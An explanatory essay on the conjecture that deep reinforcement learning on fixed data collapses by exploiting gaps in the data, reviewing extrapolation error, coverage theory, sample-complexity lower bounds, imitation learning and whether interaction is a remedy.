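# Does training a deep reinforcement learner on fixed data always end in exploited gaps, and does interaction prevent it?

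## The claim and the concepts behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network, a function with a very large number of weights that training adjusts gradually. Usually the agent acts, observes the result and trains on it. In some fields this is unacceptable. A hospital, for example, would not let a half-trained program experiment on patients. But hospitals have records of what doctors tried and how the patients fared, and an agent could in principle learn from those. Researchers call learning from fixed data like this offline reinforcement learning.

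In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) proposed a "working conjecture" that deep reinforcement learning for control, which involves choosing actions and not just predicting, is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution". They based it on experiments, mostly with agents that play Atari video games.

"Unstable" here means that the agent's play deteriorates as training continues. In the experiments behind the conjecture, even an exact copy of a skilled agent soon lost its skill in most games when it trained on that agent's play. This is surprising because fixed data might be expected to make learning easier. Ostrovski and colleagues note that unchanging data simplify the mathematical analysis of learning. An agent that acts keeps changing its own training examples, which Plaat (2026), in the textbook *Learning to Play*,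 lists as a source of cycles and other anomalies.

They claim that training a network indefinitely on fixed data ends in "exploitation of gaps in the data", which they call "akin to the over-fitting" of a classifier trained too long on one set of examples. A gap is a combination of situation and action that appears rarely or never in the data, so training hardly constrains the network's estimate of its value. "Exploitation" is a figure of speech, since the agent doesn't search for gaps. It takes the action with the highest estimate, and an unconstrained estimate can be the highest by accident.

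They propose interaction as the remedy, meaning that the agent generates "at least moderate amounts" of its own experience. A regulariser is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training objective in ways that do harm elsewhere, and they describe interaction as a powerful one that is "for the most part" necessary.

The diagnosis covers only training "without strong explicit regularization or additional inductive bias", where inductive bias means a built-in preference for some solutions over others. In a blog post that summarises the paper, Ostrovski and colleagues print the sentence about instability without this qualification, under the label "Conjecture", and add the qualification in the next paragraph. The qualification makes the claim much weaker and also harder to refute. Nobody has defined how strong the regularisation must be to count as "strong", so a defender could credit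 any success without interaction to the regulariser. The word "indefinitely" also makes the claim harder to refute, because it excludes agents whose training stops early.

Whether fixed data cause the failure and whether only interaction can prevent it are separate questions. Fixed data might well be the cause, but some other constraint on the network might prevent the failure just as well as interaction does.

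### Q-learning in a game of three squares

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the basic concepts with a tiny game. Three squares stand in a column, and on each turn the player moves up or down. Moving down from the bottom square ends the game and scores 1 point. Moving up from the top square also ends the game but scores nothing, as do all other moves while the game continues.

The square the player stands on is the *state*, a move is an *action*, and the point is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy here is "always go down". The *return* is the total reward the player collects, with later rewards usually multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a player who walks straight down from the top square earns the point on the third move, for a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

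A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following some policy from then on. If the player makes the best moves afterwards, going down is worth 1 from the bottom square, 0.9 from the middle and 0.81 from the top. Going up from the middle is worth about 0.73, because the player has to walk back. Going up from the top is worth 0. An agent can choose its actions from these values alone by following the *greedy policy*, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

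At the start it does not know them. Q-learning, the method behind most of the experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues, estimates them from single moves. After each move the agent has four facts: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It then adjusts one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action estimated to be best in the next state. The learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

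Murphy starts all the estimates at 0 and sets η to 1, so each update completely replaces the old estimate. In the first game the player eventually steps off the bottom and scores, and Q(bottom, down) becomes 1. In the second game the player moves from the middle to the bottom. That move earns nothing, but the next state now has an estimated value of 1, so Q(middle, down) becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third game the reward's effect spreads back one more square, and Q(top, down) becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

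The update in the second game used the agent's own estimate for the bottom square. Using current estimates as training targets is called *bootstrapping*. It is efficient, but it also spreads mistakes. If the estimate for the bottom square had wrongly been 5, the update would have set the middle square's estimate to 4.5. The alternative is to wait until the game ends and train on the return the player actually collected, which researchers call a Monte Carlo target. This target contains no estimates, but it varies more from game to game.

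An agent that always follows its current estimates may never find anything better, so some exploration is necessary. The common method is the ε-greedy policy. In Plaat's version, with ε = 0.1, the agent takes the action it estimates to be best 90% of the time and a different action, chosen at random, the other 10%.

### From a table to a network

The three-square game has six Q-values, which fit in a table. Murphy reports a theorem that Q-learning with a table converges to the correct values if every state-action pair keeps coming up and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The data can come from anywhere, including another system's logs. So with a table, a fixed source of data does no harm as long as it covers every state-action pair.

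Atari games have far too many possible screens to list their Q-values in a table. The agent uses *function approximation*, in which a network takes the screen as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. Plaat points out that such a network has far fewer weights than there are states, and that this lets it assign sensible values to screens it was not trained on. Because all inputs share these weights, adjusting them for one input also changes the outputs for others.

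Suppose a network learns the three-square game from the records of a player who always goes down. Training raises Q(middle, down) to 0.9. Because both estimates depend on the same weights, Q(middle, up) may rise too, perhaps to 0.95, and the records contain no upward move that would lower it. A greedy agent then goes up from the middle. If the same has happened at the top square, the agent leaves by the wrong exit and gets no reward. An agent using the table would have played perfectly, because the table would have kept its initial 0 for every upward move. Errors like the network's, in estimates for state-action pairs that the data barely cover, are called *extrapolation error*.

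The deep Q-network, or DQN, which outscored people at a number of Atari games, made the combination of neural networks and Q-learning famous. Ostrovski and colleagues used a close descendant of it. DQN keeps a *replay buffer*, a store of recent moves from which training draws random batches. The agent can therefore learn from each move many times, and the random draws break up the runs of near-identical moments that come from playing a game in sequence.

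The buffer also complicates the distinction between on-policy and off-policy data. *On-policy* data come from the policy now in training, and *off-policy* data from any other policy. Most of the data in a replay buffer come from earlier versions of the agent, so they are off-policy, yet the agent generated all of them. When Ostrovski and colleagues recommend interaction, they mean training on data the agent generated itself, which need not be strictly on-policy. They want the agent's current errors to appear soon in its training data. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL (2025)*, which applies their experimental design to agents that learn a model of their environment, similarly describes acting as a mechanism of self-correction.

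Methods also differ in which policy they evaluate. Q-learning, an off-policy method, uses the maximum value over next actions in its target, whatever the player did next. SARSA instead uses the value of the action taken, so it estimates the value of the policy that is playing. Only off-policy methods can improve on a stored record of someone else's decisions, which is why Plaat singles them out for medical data.

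An offline learner does not act to collect data. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define offline learning as learning the best possible policy from a static dataset produced by some *behaviour policy*, which may be unknown. DQN can easily be made offline by filling its buffer with recorded moves and collecting no new ones. The program will still run, but it may not learn anything useful. Levine and colleagues warn that many methods that can handle off-policy data fail without fresh data.

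### Over-fitting, and why control is different

In supervised learning, a model trains on examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and the aim is to do well on new examples from the same source. *Over-fitting* happens when the model keeps improving on its training examples but gets worse on new ones, because it has begun to fit chance patterns in the training sample.

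Language models offer a current example. They train by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in recorded text, so the text supplies the answers. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on repeated passes over only 200 million tokens. The repetition helped at first, but after too many passes the error on held-out text rose. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a larger model on repeated passes over a billion tokens. With large training batches, the error on the training text kept falling while the error on held-out text stalled and then rose.

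Regularisers soften this. The usual one is weight decay, which steadily pulls a network's weights towards zero. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and that with such tuning bigger models became reliably better instead of worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training (2026)* likewise reports that strong weight decay cut a fitted measure of over-fitting by about 70%. Smaller batches make each training step noisier, and that noise probably had a similar effect in Min's experiments. With smaller batches, the best stopping point for the larger model moved from 8 passes over the data to 20, and changes to the training recipe moved it to 32. Still, there was a best stopping point every time. Even with their heavy weight decay, Kim and colleagues got the best results with 8 to 16 passes.

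In supervised learning, strong enough regularisation can delay the damage for a long time without new data. If Ostrovski and colleagues' analogy holds, we would expect something similar in reinforcement learning, and they allow for this by making an exception for strong regularisation.

The analogy is limited, as they also point out, because an agent's mistakes affect what it meets next, while a classifier's mistakes don't affect which photograph comes next. If the agent in the three-square game wrongly goes up from the middle, it lands on the top square, for which a record of players who started in the middle and always went down contains no data. A small error can therefore lead the agent to states where its estimates are even worse.

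Levine and colleagues quantify this with a deliberately generous case, in which the records give the correct action for every recorded situation and the agent learns to copy these actions, erring with probability ε on situations like the recorded ones. In a game of H steps, the best general guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because the agent has a small chance of straying at each step and may then keep erring for the rest of the game. If the agent instead gathers situations by following its own policy, and learns the correct action for those, the guarantee grows only as Hε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes against 0.1, leaving aside a constant. These are worst-case figures, and the comparison somewhat favors interaction, because the acting agent also receives an expert's answer for every new situation, while an ordinary reinforcement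 learner gets only rewards.

### A fixed dataset and a fixed distribution

Ostrovski and colleagues wrote about a fixed data *distribution* and compared the problem to over-training on a fixed *dataset*. The two are easy to confuse. A fixed dataset is a finite recording, such as a million moves, that nobody adds to. A fixed distribution is an unchanging source that may keep producing new data indefinitely. For example, if researchers freeze a policy and let it keep playing, each game is new, but the games are always of the same kind.

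In supervised learning, replacing a fixed dataset with a constant supply of fresh data largely prevents overfitting. A model that trains on an endless supply of new photographs has nothing to memorise, because each batch is in effect a held-out test. Most language models have been trained this way, with a single pass over a vast body of text, and repetition became a concern only as good text began to run short.

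An agent can still fail on an endless stream of data, because some situations may rarely appear in it. If the stream comes from a frozen ε-greedy player with ε = 0.1 in some longer game, a situation that arises only after five particular departures from the player's favoured moves will turn up at most about once in 100,000 attempts. A learner that stores a separate value for each situation in a table can learn from these rare samples, given time. A network fits all situations with the same weights, and the common ones dominate the fit. Ostrovski and colleagues hold that errors on such rare cases can persist however many samples arrive. They tried two kinds of fixed data, a frozen player that kept playing and a frozen buffer of a million moves. The agent's play collapsed with both, somewhat faster with the endless stream.

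If an agent collapses when trained on the buffer or any other finite recording, memorising the sample could be the cause, and a larger recording might be enough to prevent it. Memorising a finite sample cannot explain a collapse on the stream, because the stream never runs out of data. Evidence from the stream therefore tests the conjecture more sharply than evidence from finite recordings.

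## Theory: how gaps in fixed data produce bad policies

In the three-square game, one wrong estimate by the network was enough to send the agent out of the wrong exit. With more actions and longer games, such mistakes become systematic, because a greedy agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, which favors actions the network has overestimated.

Training adjusts the network until its estimates fit the targets for the state-action pairs in the data. Its estimates for all other pairs are guesses, some too high and others too low. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick overestimated actions, while underestimates do little harm. The chosen action may then lead to a state that the behaviour policy rarely or never reached. The data constrain even fewer of the estimates there, so the agent again chooses among guesses.

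### A decision with 18 actions

An Atari joystick with its button allows 18 actions. Suppose that in some state the data cover only one of them, worth 1.0, and that the network estimates its value exactly. The other 17 are each worth 0.5, but the network estimates each at 0.5 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3.

An uncovered action looks better than the good one if its error exceeds 0.5, or 1.67 standard deviations. This happens 4.8% of the time for a single action. The chance that the estimates for all 17 uncovered actions stay below 1.0 is 0.952 to the power of 17, or about 43%. In the other 57% of cases, the greedy agent takes an action worth half as much as the one in its data.

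The agent also overestimates its reward. The highest of the 18 estimates averages about 1.08, while the policy that acts on it earns about 0.72. Taking the maximum creates this bias, even though each individual estimate is unbiased.

Recording the same player for longer would not help, because it would add no data about the other 17 actions. If the player sometimes took those actions and the extra data halved the errors, to 0.15, the chance of a wrong choice would fall from 57% to less than 1%. An agent that interacts with the environment gets such data automatically, because it tries the overrated action and sees that the result is worse than predicted.

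The 57% depends heavily on the assumptions. With two uncovered actions instead of 17, it would be 9%. Ostrovski and colleagues note that Pong, an exception to many of their results, has only three actions and that in many situations the choice has no lasting consequences. A real network's errors are also unlikely to be independent. If all 17 errors were identical, the chance would be only 4.8%. But a network trained only on an action worth 1.0 may output values near 1.0 for the others too. If the guesses centred on 0.8 instead of 0.5, the chance would be over 99%.

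In a longer game, the agent faces this choice repeatedly. If its errors were independent, it would make ten good choices in a row about once in 4,000 attempts.

The value estimates in this example could come from ordinary regression on the returns the recorded player collected, without any bootstrapping. This distinguishes the problem from the "deadly triad", the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data that can make value estimates diverge during training. Ostrovski and colleagues describe a failure that does not require such divergence and appears when the agent acts and reaches unfamiliar states, even if the estimates fit the data well.

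### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, coined the term "extrapolation error" and named three sources of it.

*Absent data* is the problem in the example above. If a state-action pair is missing from the dataset, the error in its estimate depends on how much similar data there is and how well the network generalises from it. Without enough similar data, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

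*Model bias* arises when actions have random outcomes and the data contain too few examples of those outcomes. Suppose a risky move wins one time in ten, but it appears only twice in the data and wins both times. Q-learning on these data will treat the move as a sure win, however long it trains.

*Training mismatch* can occur even with plenty of data. Training minimises the average error over the data, so a situation that makes up a thousandth of the data gets a thousandth of the weight, even if the new policy spends half its time there. Giving such situations more weight can help, but only if they appear in the data.

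Unlimited data from a fixed policy would eliminate only some of the three sources of error. Model bias would disappear, because the observed transition frequencies for each state-action pair that keeps appearing converge to the true probabilities. Training mismatch would remain if the learner stores its values in a neural network, but not if it uses a table. Absent data would remain a problem in both cases.

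Data from an expert usually cover very few actions, even though they may look ideal. In one experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues trained an agent on a million moves by a skilled controller of a simulated one-legged robot. The agent soon started taking actions the expert would not have taken, and it failed to learn the task.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed batch of data, with its values stored in a table, converges to the optimal values of a decision process implied by the batch. This process has the same states and actions as the real one, plus an extra final state, but its transition probabilities are the frequencies in the batch. If an action taken in a given state led to one state three times out of four and to another once, the implied probabilities are 75% and 25%. If an action never appears in a given state, taking it there leads to the extra final state, and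 the reward equals the value the table held for that state and action before training.

So Q-learning with a table finds the best policy for a world that may differ from the real one. In the three-square game, the table worked because its entries started at 0, which made every untried move worthless. If they had started at 1, the implied process would have given 1 point for going up from the top square, a move that ends the real game with nothing. The agent would have valued going down from there at only 0.9, so it would have left by the wrong exit, however long it trained on the same records.

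A policy's value in the process implied by the batch is correct, whatever the rewards, only if the implied transition probabilities match the real ones for every state-action pair the policy visits. Matching them may take infinite data if outcomes are random. If outcomes are deterministic, one example of each pair is enough, so the error is zero for exactly those policies that visit only state-action pairs in the batch.

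The theorem does not carry over to networks, because each update can change a network's estimate for an untried action, whereas a table keeps its initial entry. With a network, the agent is in effect solving an implied process whose imaginary rewards keep changing during training.

### How errors spread

Bootstrapping spreads these errors to state-action pairs that the data do cover. The target for a recorded action uses the recorded next state, but it takes the maximum estimated value over all actions in that state, including actions nobody tried. If the state with 18 actions comes next, it adds 1.08γ to the target on average, when it should add 1.0γ.

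Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how the errors accumulate. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the total error after k rounds of training, meaning the distance between the estimate and the true value under the best play. Let δₖ(s, a) be the fitting error of the latest round, meaning the distance between the new estimate and the exact target computed from the previous estimates. Then:

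ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′) ]

The total error is at most the latest fitting error plus γ times the worst previous error among the next actions, averaged over the possible next states. (Kumar and colleagues put the maximum outside the average, which makes no difference if the next state is certain. The version here also holds when it is random.)

Even small fitting errors can add up. If δ is 0.01 everywhere and γ is 0.99, the upper limit on the total error rises towards 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which is 100 times δ. For pairs outside the data, δ may be much larger, because training never reduces it directly. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the recorded player mostly walks to the wrong corner. Ordinary Q-learning updates carry large errors from rarely visited squares into frequently visited ones.

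How much harm this does depends on how far the agent's policies stray from the data. Theorists measure that distance with a *concentrability coefficient*, C. In its usual form, C is the largest value, over all policies and state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits the pair divided by how often the pair appears in the data. If some policy spends a tenth of its time on a pair that makes up a thousandth of the data, C is at least 100. If a policy can reach a pair that is missing from the data, C is infinite. C is never below 1, and it equals 1 when, for example, the data come from the only policy under consideration.

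Kumar and colleagues use a version of C that gives different weights to different future steps. When the agent may choose any action, their bound on how far its policy eventually falls short of the best one is:

shortfall ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × C × δ̄

Here δ̄ is the fitting error for the worst action in each state, averaged over the states in the data. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 9,900, so the bound guarantees little unless the other two factors are very small. Restricting which actions the agent may take can reduce C, but it can also rule out the best policy.

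Requiring a small C for every policy is often stricter than necessary. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a single choice between a good and a bad option, where the recorded player nearly always chose the good one. If the bad option makes up a thousandth of the data, C is 1,000 because some policies always choose that option, yet a good policy should be easy to find. Many theorists therefore assume only *partial coverage*, meaning that the data cover the best policy. This isn't enough for ordinary Q-learning. In the decision with 18 actions, the data cover the best action perfectly, but the agent still goes wrong 57% of the time. Partial coverage helps only a learner that is cautious about unfamiliar actions.

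### Limits that apply to every algorithm

The failures so far come from particular ways of learning, and a better algorithm might avoid them. But several theorems limit what any algorithm can do, regularised or not. They typically show that, for some family of environments and data, any algorithm needs a minimum number of samples to do well on the whole family.

Even judging a policy from fixed data can be hard. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, contrast this with supervised learning, where testing on held-out data is easy. By the formula they cite, 10,000 held-out photographs are enough to estimate a classifier's error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The direct counterpart for a policy is importance sampling, which weights each recorded game by how much more likely the new policy was to produce it than the old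 one. This weight is a product of ratios, one for each step. If the recorded player chose randomly between two actions for 20 steps, only about one game in a million matches a given plan. An offline agent's decline may therefore go unnoticed until it acts, whereas held-out data easily reveals over-fitting in a classifier.

Methods that estimate Q-values can avoid this explosion because they combine evidence from different games that pass through the same state. They instead require assumptions about the data's coverage and what the network can represent.

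Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that the problem can arise without function approximation. They assume that whoever collects the data must choose a policy in advance, without knowing the environment. With A actions, S states and games of H steps, finding a policy within ε of the best can take on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² games. The hard case resembles a combination lock, in which only one sequence of actions earns the reward. With four actions and ten steps, a random player opens the lock about once in a million games. An agent that adapts its exploration to what it has already found needs far fewer games, and the number grows only polynomially.

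Xiao and colleagues also prove that data from an already good policy do not make it any easier to halve the remaining gap between that policy and the best one. Their theorem concerns failure to improve, while Ostrovski and colleagues observed agents losing a skill they already had. A learner that only copied a skilled player would keep the skill, but it could not open a lock that nobody in the data had opened.

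Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study a setting where each state-action pair has d numerical features, the true Q-values of every policy are exact weighted sums of those features, and the data cover all the features evenly. Under these conditions, supervised learning would need only a modest number of examples to predict accurately everywhere. But over H steps, any offline RL algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples just to estimate the value of a given policy, and finding a good policy can be equally hard.

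In their construction, one state at each step never appears in the data. Its features combine those of the d/2 recorded states so that its value is √(d/2) times theirs. With d = 8, this doubles the value at every step. The recorded rewards are all zero until the last step, where they are coin flips that pay +1 or −1. If the coins are fair, the policy is worth 0. If the game has ten steps and the coins pay 1/1,024 on average, the doubling makes the policy worth 1. Telling the two kinds of coin apart takes on the order of a million flips, and each further step multiplies that number by four. An agent that could interact with the game could tell them apart by playing once from the starting state.

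This is a gap because the data cover every feature but not every state. Even covering every state may not solve the problem. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that efficient learning is impossible in general without some limit on C. They also conjectured that a limit on C isn't enough, even if the learner can represent the true values, a condition called *realizability*.

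Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. In their environment, the agent makes only one real choice, between action 1, which earns a known reward, and action 2, which leads to one of many middle states and from there to a prize with some probability. The data cover all middle states evenly, including some that no policy can reach and that never lead to the prize. The learner does not know which states these are.

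In one version, half of the middle states are reachable and each leads to the prize with probability 1/4. In another, a quarter are reachable and each leads to the prize with probability 1/2. In both, one in eight of the recorded moves from middle states ends at the prize, but action 2 is the right choice only in the version with probability 1/2. To tell the versions apart, the learner has to connect separate records of the same middle states, and such repeats are rare when there are many states. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, even though C is at most 16 and the learner has to choose between only two candidate value functions.

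The data here include every reachable state, but irrelevant extra states cause a problem that Foster and colleagues call "over-coverage". A second theorem extends the result, in a slightly weaker form, to data that actual policies generate. Fixed data can therefore mislead a learner even when there are no gaps to exploit. The barrier rises slowly, with the cube root of the number of states, which is only a thousand for a billion states.

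It also matters whether the data contains complete games or only separate moves. Foster and colleagues give the learner separate moves, without saying which ones belong to the same game. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) shows that complete games allow efficient learning if C is limited and the Q-values of every policy are weighted sums of known features. A complete game shows which middle state followed action 2 and whether the game ended at the prize, while a separate record of action 2 shows only the middle state.

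Another way to restore learning is to assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that the learner can represent the exact targets computed from any set of values it can represent. Together with a limit on C, this guarantees efficient learning with standard methods. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that completeness is not enough when the data cover only the best policy. The number of samples needed can still grow with the smaller of √S and 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest margin between the best action and the runner-up. Even when the data leave only a few possible value functions, the learner may be unable to decide which policy is safe.

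Liu and colleagues also identify extra conditions that make learning feasible again, such as a clear margin between the best action and the others, or an objective that penalises departures from a reference policy. This penalty is an explicit regulariser, so the second condition fits the exception that Ostrovski and colleagues make for strong regularisation.

### Does the failure occur on any fixed data?

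These theorems show that fixed data can be insufficient, not that they almost always are. The failure disappears when the learner stores values in a table and a fixed source supplies enough samples of every state-action pair. According to results that Xiao and colleagues review, the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy is then roughly proportional to the number of pairs, and it grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the length of the game.

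Ostrovski and colleagues accept that with exact functions such as tables, "with sufficient data, extrapolation error can be avoided entirely". Their conjecture is about deep reinforcement learning, so the tabular case does not refute it. But that case does show that keeping the data fixed isn't harmful by itself. It becomes harmful when combined with poor coverage, function approximation, or both.

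Function approximation does not always cause failure either, because completeness and a limited C are enough for a guarantee, and neither requires a table. But it is hard to know whether a given network satisfies completeness. Foster and colleagues point out that adding a single function to the set a learner can represent may violate completeness, so a larger network is not automatically safer. They also note that if outcomes are not random, realizability and a limited C are enough for one existing algorithm. Atari games are deterministic unless researchers add randomness, so the over-coverage barrier need not apply to them.

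Limited C is the less realistic assumption for the experiments behind the conjecture. The frozen player described earlier makes five particular departures from its favoured moves about once in 100,000 attempts. A policy that makes them every time visits the resulting states about 100,000 times as often as they appear in the data, and at that ratio the theorems offer no useful guarantee for a network.

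The lower bounds are an equally poor guide to how a network will behave in practice. They prove that hard environments exist, but Atari games may not be among them. The available datasets may also be unusually easy. Xiao and colleagues observe that promising offline results almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, and they consider such data unrealistic.

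More importantly, the lower bounds are on the number of samples needed, while the conjecture is about training for too long. None of the bounds implies that an agent will first play well and then get worse as it keeps training on the same source.

These theorems also don't describe how networks learn. Most of them treat a network as a set of functions from which an algorithm can choose. In practice, many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well but can differ widely on actions outside it. Which one training reaches depends on the initial weights, the architecture, the optimiser and the number of updates. In the decision with 18 actions, the chance of a wrong choice ranged from about 5% to over 99% depending on how the errors were distributed, and no general theorem gives that distribution for a deep network. Ostrovski and colleagues say that guarantees for non-linear networks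 are mostly lacking.

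## Theory: how acting corrects a learner's errors

An agent that acts can discover that an action is worse than its network estimates. In the state with 18 actions, suppose the network estimates an untried action's value at 1.2 when its true value is 0.5. A greedy agent takes that action, receives 0.5 and adds the result to its data. Training then lowers the estimate, and the agent next takes whichever action has the highest estimate. Kumar, Gupta and Levine call this "corrective feedback" in *DisCor* (2020).

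The agent needs few tests because it tries only the actions that its errors make attractive. On average, 0.8 of the 17 uncovered actions have estimates above 1.0 (17 × 4.8%). An agent that keeps trying the top-rated action and correcting its estimate will therefore settle on the good action after 0.8 tests on average, and after at most three in over 99% of cases, whereas testing all the uncovered actions would take 17. Even if the guesses centre on 0.8, which made a wrong choice almost certain offline, the average is 4.3 tests. These figures assume that a single trial reveals an action's value and that correcting one estimate does not change the others. Random rewards would require several trials per action, and in a network each correction also shifts other estimates, making them more or less accurate.

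Underestimates are harder to correct. Suppose one untried action is really worth 1.5 but the network estimates its value at 0.9. A greedy agent never takes it, so the error persists. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks each of its 17 less favoured actions on about 0.6% of its visits to the state, so it needs about 170 visits on average to try this one. Ostrovski and colleagues say that exploitation corrects overestimates and exploration corrects underestimates. In this example, an agent that never explores misses an improvement but still earns 1.0, as much as the recorded player. Correcting overestimates therefore matters most for preventing the kind of collapse behind the conjecture.

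A learner that chooses each test in light of earlier results can need far fewer tests. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, constructs a problem with a continuous range of actions, in which one tiny region may or may not contain a reward. Each action also leads to a second state with a probability that depends on how close the action is to that region. An online learner can use a few tests to work out where the region is, then check it for a reward. A batch learner has to choose all its tests in advance, so even the best plan must search the whole range. With 12 features and γ = 0.99, the online learner needs 12 tests, while Zanette's formula gives a minimum of over 600,000 for the batch learner. Both learners see the exact rewards and probabilities for every action they test, so repeating the same actions would not help. But the online learner in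 the proof follows a plan designed for this problem, and an ordinary greedy agent might do much worse.

### Expert answers for the learner's own mistakes

Imitation learning shows more precisely why it matters whether the data contain the expert's states or the learner's own. As noted earlier, a learner that copies an expert makes H²ε mistakes in the worst case in a game of H steps, or Hε if it learns the correct action for the states it reaches itself. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved the first bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, a practical method that achieves the second under certain conditions.

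The earlier figures of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 per step on the expert's states show where the quadratic bound comes from. A first mistake at step 1 may lead to 100 mistakes in total, a first mistake at step 2 to 99, and so on. The expected total is therefore at most 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5. If all of this error falls on the first step, the chance of a mistake there is 0.1 and the expected total can reach 10, which equals H²ε.

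The linear bound comes from considering games in which the learner plays the first few steps and the expert plays the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes a single decision, in a state that the learner reached by its own play. Let ε now be the learner's error rate on such states, and let u be the largest loss that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra step then adds a loss of at most uε on average. After H such changes the learner plays the whole game, so the total loss is at most uHε.

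DAgger trains the learner on the states that ε now refers to. It first trains a policy on the expert's games. It then lets that policy play, asks the expert which action it would have taken in each state the policy reached, adds these answers to the data and retrains on everything. It repeats this many times and keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

The advantage depends on u, which is small when a driver can steer back onto the road after a mistake. If one mistake sends the car over a cliff, u may be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which is generally not true for deep networks.

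More recent work has narrowed the gap between the two approaches. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies offline imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner more when it gave the expert's action less probability. The paper assumes that the expert always acts the same way in a given state and that the learner can represent the expert's policy. If the learner also uses the same weights at every step of the game, as most practical systems do, the number of expert games it needs grows only linearly with H.

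In their proof, Foster, Block and Misra analyze whole games instead of single steps. Until the learner first departs from the expert, both visit the same states. The chance of a departure during the game is therefore the same whichever of them is playing, and training on the expert's games can make it small. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no online method can improve on this rate for every set of policies. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, the learner's relative performance did not worsen in longer games. They still expect interaction to help in practice, for example when the learner can't represent the expert exactly.

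So errors need not compound when an agent learns from fixed data, even if it uses a neural network. But copying the expert is easier than Q-learning, because it needs no value estimates for actions the expert never took.

### Coverability

The coefficient C from the last section measures how well a given dataset covers the policies an agent might follow. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines *coverability* as the smallest C possible if someone who knew the environment completely chose the data. Coverability describes the environment and does not depend on any dataset.

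Each state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it at a given step. Coverability is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, taken at the step where the sum is largest. In the decision with 18 actions, each action has a policy that takes it with certainty, so the sum is 18. Data that contain all the actions equally often achieve this value.

Coverability is low when different policies mostly lead to the same situations. It can be low even if the number of possible observations is vast. For example, if the screens of an Atari game are pictures of a much smaller number of underlying game states, coverability is at most the number of those states times the number of actions.

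Xie and colleagues prove that low coverability and Bellman completeness are enough for efficient online learning, even if the agent doesn't know what good data would look like. Their proof uses an existing algorithm called GOLF, which keeps all the value functions that fit the data so far. In each game, the agent acts on the one with the highest estimated return. The true values very probably remain among the candidates, so this estimate is at least as high as the best achievable return. The agent then either does about as well as the best policy or collects evidence that the estimate was too high. If coverability is low, it cannot keep running into substantially new situations, so games in which it does much worse than estimated become rare. Over N games, its total shortfall relative to the best policy grows no faster than H√(C_cov × N), ignoring logarithmic factors, where C_cov is the coverability,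 so the bound on the average shortfall per game halves when N quadruples.

An online learner therefore needs an environment in which good coverage is possible, while an offline learner needs data that already have it. But online learning is not always easier, since a cautious offline learner can sometimes manage with data that cover only the best policy. As Xie and colleagues point out, the corresponding condition for online learning would be that such data could exist, which is true in any environment and so does not guarantee that online learning will work well.

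Suppose the combination lock from the last section, with its ten steps and four actions, gives no sign of progress until the end. A recording of one successful attempt gives an offline learner the answer. An online learner has to guess and needs about half a million attempts on average. The coverability is about a million if the state includes all the moves so far.

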